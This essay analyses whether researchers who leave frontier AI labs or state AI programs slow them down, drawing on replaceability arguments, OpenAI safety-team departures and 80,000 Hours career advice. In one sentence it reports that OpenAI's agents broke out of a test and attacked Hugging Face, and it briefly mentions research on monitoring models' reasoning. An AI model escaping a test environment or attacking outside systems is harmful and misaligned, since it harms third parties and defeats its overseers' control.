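*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to star scientists' subjects after the scientists died. Unlike the study of coauthors a decade earlier, it included deaths after a long illness, which brought the sample to 452 scientists. An algorithm grouped related medical papers into small subfields by comparing their words and keywords. The researchers then compared 3,076 subfields in which a star had died with 31,142 similar ones in which the star had lived.

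After a star scientist died, their collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the increase among outsiders made up for their decline within five years. Total output rose by about 5 percent, although that estimate was imprecise. It also excludes the star's own papers, so it doesn't show that the subfield produced more than it would have if the star had lived.

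The newcomers mostly came from other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The stars didn't appear to have used their control of grants or journals to keep them out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure on her own subject, and more of them entered after the death of an especially accomplished scientist. Fewer entered where the star's former collaborators formed a tight group or had influence over funding and publication.

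This is discouraging for someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast everywhere. If the same thing happened in AI, a leading figure's departure would slow down her own circle but encourage others to try something new and perhaps better, so her field might change direction without slowing down.

But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to "big science" such as particle physics, where research needs so much specialized capital that a few large teams dominate. Building frontier AI models is similar. A biologist with a modest grant can move into a dead rival's subject, but a chief designer's departure doesn't give outsiders the capital to train a frontier model. The findings should apply better to cheaper work, such as finding a more efficient training method on a small model.

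It applies even less to a single classified program. Outsiders can't join one on their own initiative, and many may not know which problems it is working on. Its managers have to find a successor themselves, and if they promote the leaver's deputy, the program may continue with her approach but fewer of her ideas. A government can still benefit from outsiders indirectly, by buying a model from a company that tried something different.

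### A resignation is not a death

Someone who resigns can spend a month explaining her code to a successor and answer questions by phone after that, so the studies of sudden deaths probably overstate the disruption from an orderly departure. A researcher who wants her leaving to slow the program therefore has to decide how much to help with the handover, within the limits of her contract.

A researcher who leaves also continues to have ideas. If she moves to a university and publishes, her former colleagues can read her papers, and they may suffer little of the loss that Azoulay and colleagues found among coauthors of scientists who died. If she leaves a classified project, her colleagues may no longer be allowed to discuss the work with her, which makes the effect on the project closer to that of a death.

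Where a researcher goes next matters even more when states are competing. Hans Bethe lost his university post in Tübingen in 1933 because his mother came from a Jewish family, and he later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American atomic bomb. His move deprived Germany of a physicist and gave one to its enemy. Similarly, a researcher who leaves an American program for a rival state's would change the race more than one who becomes a schoolteacher. Few people who doubt the race would consider that change an improvement.

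### What pay offers and travel limits reveal

The studies of deaths don't cover AI researchers specifically, but employers' behavior gives some idea of how hard they think AI researchers are to replace. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making his staff look sought after and his rival desperate, and a Meta executive told employees that Altman was exaggerating how common such offers were. Several OpenAI researchers did move to Meta that summer. According to Wired, two of Meta's recruits were back at OpenAI within a month.

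Offers anywhere near this large show that the companies don't regard their top researchers as interchangeable. They are much weaker evidence of what the country would lose if one of those researchers left the field. In an auction, the price depends on how much the second-highest bidder is willing to pay. If two labs each think a researcher will help them beat the other, they may bid her pay up to an enormous sum, partly to keep her from working for the competition, even though she would do much the same work at either lab.

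The offers also went to very few people. They are little evidence of how hard it is to replace an engineer who maintains a data pipeline, and a researcher can't infer from a colleague's $100 million offer that the program would struggle without her. Offers from other labs to people doing her job would be better evidence, as would her employer's response when someone in her position threatened to leave.

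The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. According to the newspaper, officials feared that travelers would give away confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States would detain them and use them as bargaining chips. The advice doesn't show that the government thinks these people are irreplaceable, because it could have both fears about people it could easily replace.

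Travel limits also do little to stop researchers from resigning. They make it harder for researchers to take their skills abroad, so one who quits is more likely to join another company in the same country. Her departure then has less effect on the national effort, regardless of how it affects her former team.

### Whether AI systems will fill the post

So far the replacement has been a person, but AI companies are also trying to automate their own research, and they report fast progress. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

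OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. According to the trade publication Help Net Security, a person still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A manager who loses a junior researcher may be able to give much of the researcher's work to such a system, but someone else on the team has to find time to supervise it.

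Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results in both cases studied. Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge a rival version of their own work harshly. Still, the result fits OpenAI's description, in which the software carries out a plan and people decide what is worth doing. It currently seems easier to automate the job of implementing experiments than the job of choosing them and recognizing wrong results.

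AI tools can also make human replacements better. A newcomer used to spend months asking colleagues how the code worked, and can now ask a model with access to all of it. This should reduce the loss when an experienced engineer leaves, though it won't help much with knowledge that nobody wrote down. Classified programs may benefit later than the labs because they can use only systems the government has approved for their networks.

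If this continues, it could weaken an old restraint on the powerful. A government or company that needs a thousand engineers for a project has to find a thousand people willing to do it, and it may have to drop a plan that most of them consider monstrous. If AI systems do nearly all the work, it needs perhaps fifty people, and it can choose them for their loyalty and ignore everyone else's objections. On this view, researchers are about to lose the influence they have through refusing to take part, partly because of their own work.

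The opposing argument is that the people who remain become more important. Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 units of work a year, and AI systems then allow 20 people to produce the same amount. Each of the 20 accounts for five units instead of one, so each vacancy reduces output by five times as much while it lasts. If the remaining jobs consist of judgments that the systems can't make, such as whether a model is safe to run, the program may depend heavily on each of those 20 people.

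A vacancy might not last long, though. The 80 laid-off researchers know the codebase and the hardware, and many may want their old jobs back. For a year or two after the layoffs, the program would have more trained replacements available than ever before. The remaining staff gain influence only if their work requires a skill that the other 80 lack, or if secrecy rules have kept the others from learning enough about it.

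Automation also limits how long a resignation can matter. If an AI system will be able to do a researcher's job in 18 months, leaving now deprives the program of at most 18 months of her work. That could still be important if the program expects to finish a dangerous system within the year, but it would matter much less if she is worried about what the program will build in the 2030s, because by then it may not need anyone in her post.

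## Would the replacement be less scrupulous?

The claim that leaving is harmful, not just pointless, assumes that the replacement would be less scrupulous. Whether a new hire would make the program more dangerous depends on how her values compare with the leaver's, how much discretion the job allows, and whether the leaver was using that discretion.

### An engineer and an evaluator

An engineer whose job is to make a training run finish sooner has few chances to act on her values. Her managers have already chosen the model, the data and the chips, and automated tests accept or reject her code. An engineer who dreads the project will write much the same code as one who loves it. The worried engineer may report an odd result that the other would ignore, but her doubts about racing a rival state don't affect what the program builds.

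An evaluator has more discretion. Suppose she tests new models for dangerous abilities and can recommend that the program delay a release. She recommends a delay in three of every ten borderline cases, and her managers accept half of her recommendations, so she delays an average of 1.5 releases. A less scrupulous evaluator recommends a delay in only one of the ten, and so delays an average of 0.5. If he replaces her, an average of one more doubtful release in every ten goes ahead on time. But if the managers ignored evaluators altogether, replacing her would not change the number of delays.

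In practice, evaluators usually share their discretion with other people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may look at the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so replacing one evaluator changes one opinion among several. In a state program, the agency that ordered the system may make the final decision itself, and if it is anxious to match a rival's deployment, the evaluator's advice could have even less influence.

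To find out whether she has been using her discretion, an evaluator should count only the decisions that an enthusiast would have made differently. A delay caused by a test server crash doesn't count. Even a total of zero isn't conclusive, since she may be saving her influence for one decision that matters. But that plan works only if she recognizes the decision when it comes, still objects to it, and has managers who will listen to someone who has never objected before.

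### Who the next hire is likely to be

A researcher who resigns on principle is usually more scrupulous than most of her colleagues, so an employer who ignores values when hiring will probably replace her with someone less scrupulous. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. She guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of all frontier-lab employees, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If a signatory left and her lab hired at random from that workforce, the replacement would have about a one in ten chance of having signed too.

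Labs don't hire at random, though. People who apply to test models for catastrophic risks mostly believe that such risks exist, so the gap in values between the person who leaves and the replacement is probably narrower in safety work than in capabilities work. An engineer's values have little effect on the result in capabilities work and more in safety work, so the fear of an unscrupulous replacement is less serious than it first appears.

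A manager who found the leaver difficult may deliberately widen the gap by looking for someone easier to manage. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) warns that most people at a lab are there partly because they believe in its decisions. A classified military program may select even more strongly, since people who object to weapons work rarely apply for a clearance to do it. But people can be scrupulous about different things. An officer with no qualms about an AI race could be stricter than a civilian researcher about testing a weapon before anyone uses it, so a leaver who worries mainly about accidents might be content with him as her successor.

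### When the scrupulous leave first

One departure can also change the team that the replacement joins. Suppose ten researchers each have a different score from 1 to 10 for how worried they are about the project, so the average is 5.5. Each resigns if her score is at least four points above the team's average. The researcher who scores 10 is 4.5 points above it, so she resigns, and the average of the other nine is 5. The researcher who scores 9 was 3.5 points above the old average but is 4 points above the new one, so she resigns too. The average then falls to 4.5, and the departures stop because the most worried remaining researcher scores 8, which is only 3.5 points above it.

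If a gap of three points instead of four were enough to make these researchers leave, four of them would go, and the average would end at 3.5. The team has become less worried only because the worried people left, and a new recruit will find fewer colleagues who share any doubts she has.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, estimated that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months, according to Fortune (2024). This is his estimate, not a company count. Some departures may have prompted others, but people may also have reacted separately to the same events.

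Some scrupulous researchers who leave one lab join another. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2026). If such a researcher moves between two contractors on the same national program, the program has as many scrupulous staff as before. But the Pentagon has been moving its classified work away from Anthropic, so a researcher who goes there now may leave that work with one fewer person inclined to object.

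Replacing worried team members with less worried ones is a loss only if the worried members were affecting what the program did. They may instead have been making it look respectable. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and the team reportedly never got it. Until that was reported, recruits and legislators could be reassured by the promise because they had no way to check it. An enthusiast in the same job might have been less useful to the company, because outsiders would have given her assurances less weight.

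Scrupulous staff also contribute skill. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Many researchers consider it a safety technique because it makes models easier to control, but it has arguably sped up the whole field, since customers want models that follow instructions. A researcher who improves such a method for a defense contractor may make its product safer and quicker to sell. If her replacement cares less about safety and is worse at the technique, the program's work could become less careful but also slower, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

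### OpenAI's safety staff since 2024

Many safety staff have publicly left OpenAI since 2024, so we can trace what happened to some of their positions. OpenAI is a company rather than a national program, but it holds defense contracts, and its safety teams test the general models on which military tools are built.

The work on controlling very advanced systems at OpenAI changed hands several times. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*), and OpenAI dissolved the team. A July 2026 Gizmodo timeline, which its writer admits may be incomplete, treats a later Mission Alignment team as the apparent successor. OpenAI disbanded that team in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". He resigned that July. Miles Brundage, who led work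 on the company's readiness for very advanced AI, had left in October 2024.

OpenAI created another team, Preparedness, in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its first leader was Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor. In mid-2024 the company moved him to research on AI reasoning, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that July after a short gap, but within a year he gave up the post to write code as an intern.

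In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI preparedness team* that, by both accounts, senior staff in different teams now cover separate subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but she pointed out that no single team had an overview of all these subjects any more.

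OpenAI filled the post of head of safety almost immediately after Johannes Heidecke left it in July 2026, following two years in the role. Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent successor (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Jain had already led safety teams at OpenAI (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). By mid-August a spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", without "interim". OpenAI also put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research who was already head of alignment (ThePrint, 2026, *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle*).

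The same summer, OpenAI also lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, who had been its head of ethics for less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The company therefore had fewer experienced insiders to promote to the next vacant safety post.

Jain and Glaese don't look like the unscrupulous replacements in the no-difference argument, since both had already worked on safety or alignment. Job titles are weak evidence of values, but it would be hard to argue from their careers that they care less about safety than Heidecke did. The change in the posts is clearer, since one executive now answers for both research and safety. That might bring safety staff closer to the important decisions or make it easier to trade safety for speed. An evaluator responsible only for biology can't object that the combined biological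 and cyber risk is too high.

The argument for staying assumes that the post will be the same whoever holds it, but an employer can reduce the post's powers when it falls vacant or while the scrupulous person still holds it. OpenAI moved Madry out of Preparedness and disbanded Achiam's team while both still worked there. Staying protects the post's discretion only if management would hesitate to take it away from that particular person.

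Some people who leave later return. Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could change the economy, so he did not resign on principle. In October he came back to work on safety with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who had asked him to return. OpenAI evidently valued his judgment, although it had filled most of the relevant posts.

We can't tell from this what the departures changed, because nobody can observe an OpenAI in which Leike and the others stayed. By 2026 the company's models were far more capable than in 2024, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Either could have affected its decisions whoever worked there. The loss of careful staff may therefore not explain why its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. That autumn the company paused some training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but this doesn't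 prove that the remaining staff were careful too.

A narrower comparison would be more informative, such as how often two successive heads of the same team recommended a delay and how often management agreed. But the later head would have tested more dangerous models, so even a large difference might have little to do with her values.

### Staying to influence the program from within

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organization "exit" and trying to change it by speaking up "voice". A researcher who chooses voice can test her ideas on models that outsiders can't use. 80,000 Hours suggests that employees can become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a small company, although it expects that complaining internally or resigning will often change nothing. It also notes that criticism is far more persuasive from a high performer. This is awkward for a researcher who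 thinks the program is dangerous, because she has to earn her influence by being good at the work she objects to.

Insiders have had some success. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for classifying dangerous abilities, before leaving in October 2026 after three and a half years, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. In September 2026 OpenAI used the framework to classify a model called Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. Infobae reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and launch while it strengthened the safeguards. It might have done so without written rules, but anyone who wanted a delay could cite the framework.

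The framework also affected that decision after Madry, the first leader of the team responsible for it, had left. An insider who gets a good rule adopted may not need to stay for it to work. Some of the credit may belong to people who had left OpenAI much earlier. Seven of its staff left in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly because of disagreements over safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 safety policy influenced OpenAI to create its own. A researcher can sometimes change her old employer by setting an example at a competitor, though that is hardly an option for someone whose only possible employer is a defense ministry.

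Robinson came to doubt that speaking up inside the company was enough. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he said he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in how OpenAI thought about safety, but that its pace made this next to impossible. His last job was to lead the writing of the safety reports that accompanied major launches. Those reports may have made the launches safer or mostly made them look careful, and he seems to have decided that the care was insufficient. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

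People who speak up can also lose their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on a well-known paper about monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and Korbak had been one of the more outspoken people inside the company about how hard Astra was to monitor. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers believed the real reason was their advocacy for safety, which the company denied. Mowshowitz argues that the dismissals will discourage others from speaking up whatever the true reason was, because OpenAI has not publicly explained what the three did.

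In a parting letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor, to honor its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed". On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Sam Altman had pledged to give such evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that the agreements fall short of that. OpenAI partly met the researchers' requests, but after leaving, they were no longer in a position to press for the rest.

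### How the job changes the insider

An insider who stays to be a restraint may gradually stop being one, most obviously because of pay. Labs often structure pay so that people earn more by staying for the first few years, and 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used its staff's equity to make leavers promise not to criticize it. The pseudonymous essayist gwern argued that in July 2025 the company could still forbid former staff to sell their shares. This gives people a financial reason to keep quiet about a danger, and keeping quiet is more comfortable if they have decided the danger is small.

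Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted also warned that researchers at a lab can change their minds about the risks because of their colleagues' influence, without hearing any good new argument. 80,000 Hours considers a complete reversal unlikely, since the leading labs take the risks at least somewhat seriously. Colleagues also sometimes have good arguments, so a researcher who becomes less worried may have learned something.

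This evidence consists of testimony and advice, which can't distinguish a change in people's views from a change in who stays. If the most worried people leave first, as in the team of ten, the remaining staff will be less worried on average even if nobody has changed her mind. Separating the two would require surveying the same employees every year, including those who have left.

Several insiders have clearly kept their fears about AI. Balesni wrote while still at OpenAI that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, responded that he too put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). Coxon and Hubinger seem to have held similar views about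 the danger, so their jobs may explain why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Coxon had worked on training more powerful models, and Hubinger on making them safe.

A job may therefore change what people do about a belief more than the belief itself. A researcher can keep saying that the project might be catastrophic while getting used to attending its meetings and approving its tests. A record of her objections would then be a better guide than her stated opinions to whether she still restrains the program.

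Government scientists usually earn less than lab researchers and have no shares to lose, so money influences them less, but loyalty may influence them more. In a program meant to keep the country ahead of a rival, colleagues can treat an objection as helping the rival, which is a more serious accusation than hurting the share price. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep friends outside the company who can help them judge their work. Someone on a classified project can't tell such friends what she is working on.

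## What have effective altruists advised about working at frontier AI labs?

The founders of 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers charity, once used replaceability to defend well-paid jobs in harmful industries. The charity now gives the argument very little weight in its advice on frontier labs.

### How replaceability rose and fell

In his 2013 paper, MacAskill also offers Sophie, the graduate who could work as a charity doctor, a job that pays $150,000 a year. She could give away two-thirds of that and live on $50,000, the same salary the charity would have paid her. If she turned down the charity job, the charity would find another doctor, but whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably give away very little. Nearly all of her donations would then be money that charities would not otherwise have received.

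MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could fund two charity workers by donating, at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. He also assumed that half the good she would have done as a charity worker would happen without her. On these figures, donating does 40 times as much good as working for a charity herself (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5). Replaceability accounts for only a factor of two, and the choice of charity accounts for a factor of ten.

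MacAskill then extends the argument to petrochemical companies, the arms industry and some kinds of financial trading, where replaceability matters more. Taking such a job can be better than refusing it if the harm would happen anyway but the donations would not. An engineer could reason the same way about doing capabilities work at a frontier lab and giving away the pay.

The replaceability argument holds only if other people are waiting to take the job. MacAskill says they are, because lucrative careers are competitive. But he also says that controversial careers pay well because fewer people want them. Both claims can be true if employers pay more than it takes to fill the posts. If they pay only just enough, nobody is waiting, and someone who refuses the job leaves it unfilled.

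Todd argued in his 2012 thesis that comparing a worker with a single replacement was too simple. In 2015 he admitted on the 80,000 Hours site that the charity had sometimes told people to make that comparison. It had also suggested that what people did in a job typically made almost no difference, and had used this to partly defend potentially harmful work.

Todd now thought that people were giving replaceability too much weight. Even if a replacement would do half of a large harm, the other half is still large. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and the top candidate is often much better than the next one. The rejected applicant will also do something else, with effects that are hard to trace.

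He apologized for the misleading advice and for taking so long to correct it. He worried that the argument had put people off useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours, by persuading them that someone else would do the work just as well. His reasons show that nobody should assume one person's effect is small, but they don't prove that it is usually large. He suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. An applicant can easily ask that, but an insider who asks what would happen if she left may reveal that she is considering it.

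MacAskill and Todd later set out a general rule in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017. They advise against careers that directly cause significant harm, even for the sake of a greater good. Such a job can damage a person's reputation, habits and motivation, and can make similar jobs more acceptable to other people. These harms don't depend on whether somebody else would have taken the job.

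They allow exceptions, for example when someone is highly confident that the benefits are about 100 times as large as the harm. If the harm is a side effect, benefits perhaps two to five times as large may be enough. These thresholds come from their rough impression of what philosophers think. Still, the rule is far stricter than the view in MacAskill's paper, where a trader who would do less harm than her replacement had a reason to take the job even if it paid no more than a harmless one.

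### The 80,000 Hours review of lab jobs

80,000 Hours first published its review of jobs at leading AI labs in June 2023. For a related article, it had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance AI capabilities. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. In the 2023 version of the review, 80,000 Hours thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, and that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm. It guessed that advancing capabilities was harmful overall, but said it was really unclear how such jobs fitted its rule about harmful careers.

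80,000 Hours had become less trusting of the labs by August 2024, when it substantially revised the review. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty and lost the power struggle that followed, and several senior safety staff had resigned. In the new version, which draws on three surveys of advisers, 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid most lab jobs, including marketing, sales, human resources and research on more powerful models, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it.

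The exceptions are jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risks, such as safety research, some governance work, writing the rules for releasing new models, and protecting models from theft. 80,000 Hours thinks such work can be worth doing even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. As of September 2026, the review listed its last substantial update as August 2024, though 80,000 Hours had made small edits since.

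Some of the advice is out of date. For instance, the review treats building ever larger models as the work most likely to speed up AI, and the training that follows as less important. Since then, reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to this later training, have become standard. An engineer who joined a post-training team because of the 2024 advice may be advancing capabilities more than she expected.

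The review says the replaceability argument "isn't that strong". A job offer suggests that you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, so an extra person means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and that common sense gives a strong moral reason not to do harmful work yourself.

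A job offer shows that the lab ranked someone first, but she may be only slightly better than a runner-up whom the lab would hire instead. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that talent is scarce. High pay alone is weak evidence of scarcity. Fast hiring is better evidence, because a lab that hires people as quickly as it can find them may not have a runner-up.

Replaceability is hard to model, which is a good reason to distrust precise figures. But leaving it out means assuming that nobody would replace an employee who leaves, which is also a guess. An insider can often do better than either by looking at her team's recent vacancies.

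One of the advisers made a different argument for taking capabilities jobs. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by about 1/6,000. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, a year of her work would make later advances arrive about an hour and a half sooner. The adviser thought that what she learned could help safety by much more than that.

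This argument doesn't depend on anyone replacing her, because her share would be just as small if nobody did. But it does depend on the size of the group, and in a national program with 300 researchers, the same calculation gives a little over a day. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical acts, but doesn't rule it out.

The surveys collected the opinions of people whom 80,000 Hours regarded as experts, so they are not evidence about how labs refill posts. The charity also has ties to Anthropic, one of the companies it assesses. The review discloses that the charity's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is relevant to a reader choosing between labs.

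### Should a careers charity advertise jobs at OpenAI?

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and critics objected to the lab jobs on it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* said that some of the listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic looked like lobbying or engineering support rather than safety work. The charity replied at the time that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, even in a job unrelated to safety.

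The dispute grew after the resignations from OpenAI in 2024. That July a forum writer called Raemon argued in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* that the company had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve free help with recruiting. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but said they would need to understand the company well and keep their own judgment, and that a public job board couldn't select for those qualities.

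Conor Barnes, who managed the 80,000 Hours job board, agreed with much of the criticism of OpenAI but kept some of its jobs listed. He said that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer. By then the only OpenAI roles the board advertised were in information security and direct safety work, with a link to the review of lab jobs. After further complaints that readers would take a listing as a recommendation anyway, 80,000 Hours changed the wording of its disclaimers.

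One commenter in a related discussion defended the listings on grounds of replaceability, arguing that OpenAI would fill the posts with capable people whatever 80,000 Hours did, so it was better if some applicants cared about safety. If so, an advertisement affects who gets the job but not how much work gets done. Raemon's complaint about free resources applies only if the advertisement gets OpenAI a better hire than it would otherwise have made, or fills a post that would have stayed empty.

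Hiring a better candidate for a safety post seems good for everyone only if the post really is about safety. One critic thought there was a 60 percent chance that a job OpenAI advertised as alignment research was mainly capabilities work. Barnes relied more on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, but said he would change his mind if a team's published research didn't match its description. A defender and a critic could therefore agree about who would replace whom and still disagree about whether to list the job.

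Barnes has also explained why jobs in AI safety and similar fields are hard to get even though employers complain that they can't find people. Many applicants have excellent credentials but lack the particular skills or background knowledge the job requires. Some organizations also don't have enough managers to take on more staff. A safety team might therefore have hundreds of applicants for a fixed number of posts and still lose a lot if its first choice went elsewhere, because the next-best applicant could be much less suitable.

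### Refusing every lab job

By 2025 some people concerned about AI risk were telling engineers never to work at a frontier lab, even on safety. They argue that the labs mainly produce more powerful models, that no lab has a workable plan for controlling systems smarter than people, and that most safety work at a lab helps excuse or enable the next model. They would rather talented engineers work on policy, or on safety research at independent organizations.

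Defenders of this position accept that an engineer who joins a lab may do no more for capabilities than the person who would otherwise have had the job. They object that she probably won't do much for safety either, and that she could do more elsewhere. Finding that labs can easily refill capabilities posts would therefore not refute them.

They also use replaceability to argue against joining a lab in order to sound the alarm later. Some employees already say in private that they would speak out if they saw an imminent danger, and a newcomer is unlikely to have better access to secret information than they do. If those employees would give the warning, the newcomer adds little. But people who promise to speak out may lose their nerve or their jobs, so another potential whistleblower could still be useful.

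Critics of the position reply that a small chance of improving something this important is very valuable. If a lab has a 20 percent chance of building a safe superintelligence, they say, raising that to 20.01 percent would be an extraordinary achievement for one person. But the same work may also speed up the lab and leave outside researchers less time. Joining makes things worse if it lowers the outsiders' chances of solving the problem by more than it raises the lab's. Nobody can measure changes this small, so the two sides are disagreeing about whether the labs have any realistic chance of success.

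Another objection is that labs need safety researchers to put outside discoveries into practice. Opponents of lab work answer that capabilities engineers could apply published safety research without those researchers' help. This is again a claim about replacement, and it is more plausible for a finished technique with clear instructions than for a rough idea that somebody has to adapt to a particular model. It also assumes that managers would give the engineers time for this work.

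### Joining the most careful lab

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares much of this pessimism, but joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the principles that its model Claude is meant to follow. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits and says neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thinks a wiser world would not let any company try to build it.

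Carlsmith believes that the only kind of argument that could justify trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else will build it anyway. This applies the no-difference argument to a whole company instead of one worker. He prefers the current world to one without Anthropic because he expects the company to do useful things that its rivals might not, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting good regulation. He adds that a fair comparison has to include what all its employees would be doing if Anthropic didn't exist.

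The argument that someone else will build it anyway also leaves out timing, since a lab can speed up its rivals by giving them something to catch up with. Carlsmith counts this among Anthropic's downsides and judges that the benefits outweigh it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also considers whether Anthropic should drop out now, as it would want every competitor to do, and answers that some competitors seem determined to continue.

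His own choice doesn't depend entirely on that judgment. He reasons that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so joining a harmful organization usually does harm. The good her particular work does can outweigh that harm, and he thinks some people he knows at more harmful organizations are right to work there. He considers his background especially suited to writing Claude's principles, so he expects a replacement would do this part of the work less well.

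This argument has the same structure as MacAskill's case for the donating trader. Most of the harm would happen without Carlsmith, or even without Anthropic, while the good he hopes to do would not. That could well be true of a philosopher in an unusual job, but it is much less likely to be true of the twentieth engineer on a team that speeds up training runs, even at the same company.

People have also revived the original argument about donations. A person helping Anthropic colleagues plan their giving said in a comment under the essay that the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one on up to a quarter. But MacAskill assumed that the person who took the job instead would give away very little. If many colleagues are also giving away their shares, a replacement might well do the same, so a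 donor may add less than she thinks.

A related worry is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care most about AI safety. Carlsmith thinks this is a real problem but joined anyway because he expected to be more useful there than elsewhere. For someone with more ordinary skills, it could be reason enough to work elsewhere. If a lab has 50 strong applicants for each safety post and a government testing institute has two, that person would probably contribute more at the institute.

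### Applying the discount to both sides

Replaceability reduces the credit for good work as well as the blame for harmful work. If a safety researcher says that the lab would have trained its model without her, she can't also claim all the benefits of her safety tests when the lab would have hired someone else to run them. She has to ask what a replacement would do both for the training and for the tests.

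Suppose a job does 10 units of harm by speeding up a dangerous program and 4 units of good by making it safer. The table shows what the person in that job adds under different assumptions about a replacement.

| Harm a replacement would do anyway | Good a replacement would do anyway | Harm she adds | Good she adds | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| 80% | 80% | 2 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
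| 90% | 20% | 1 | 3.2 | +2.2 |

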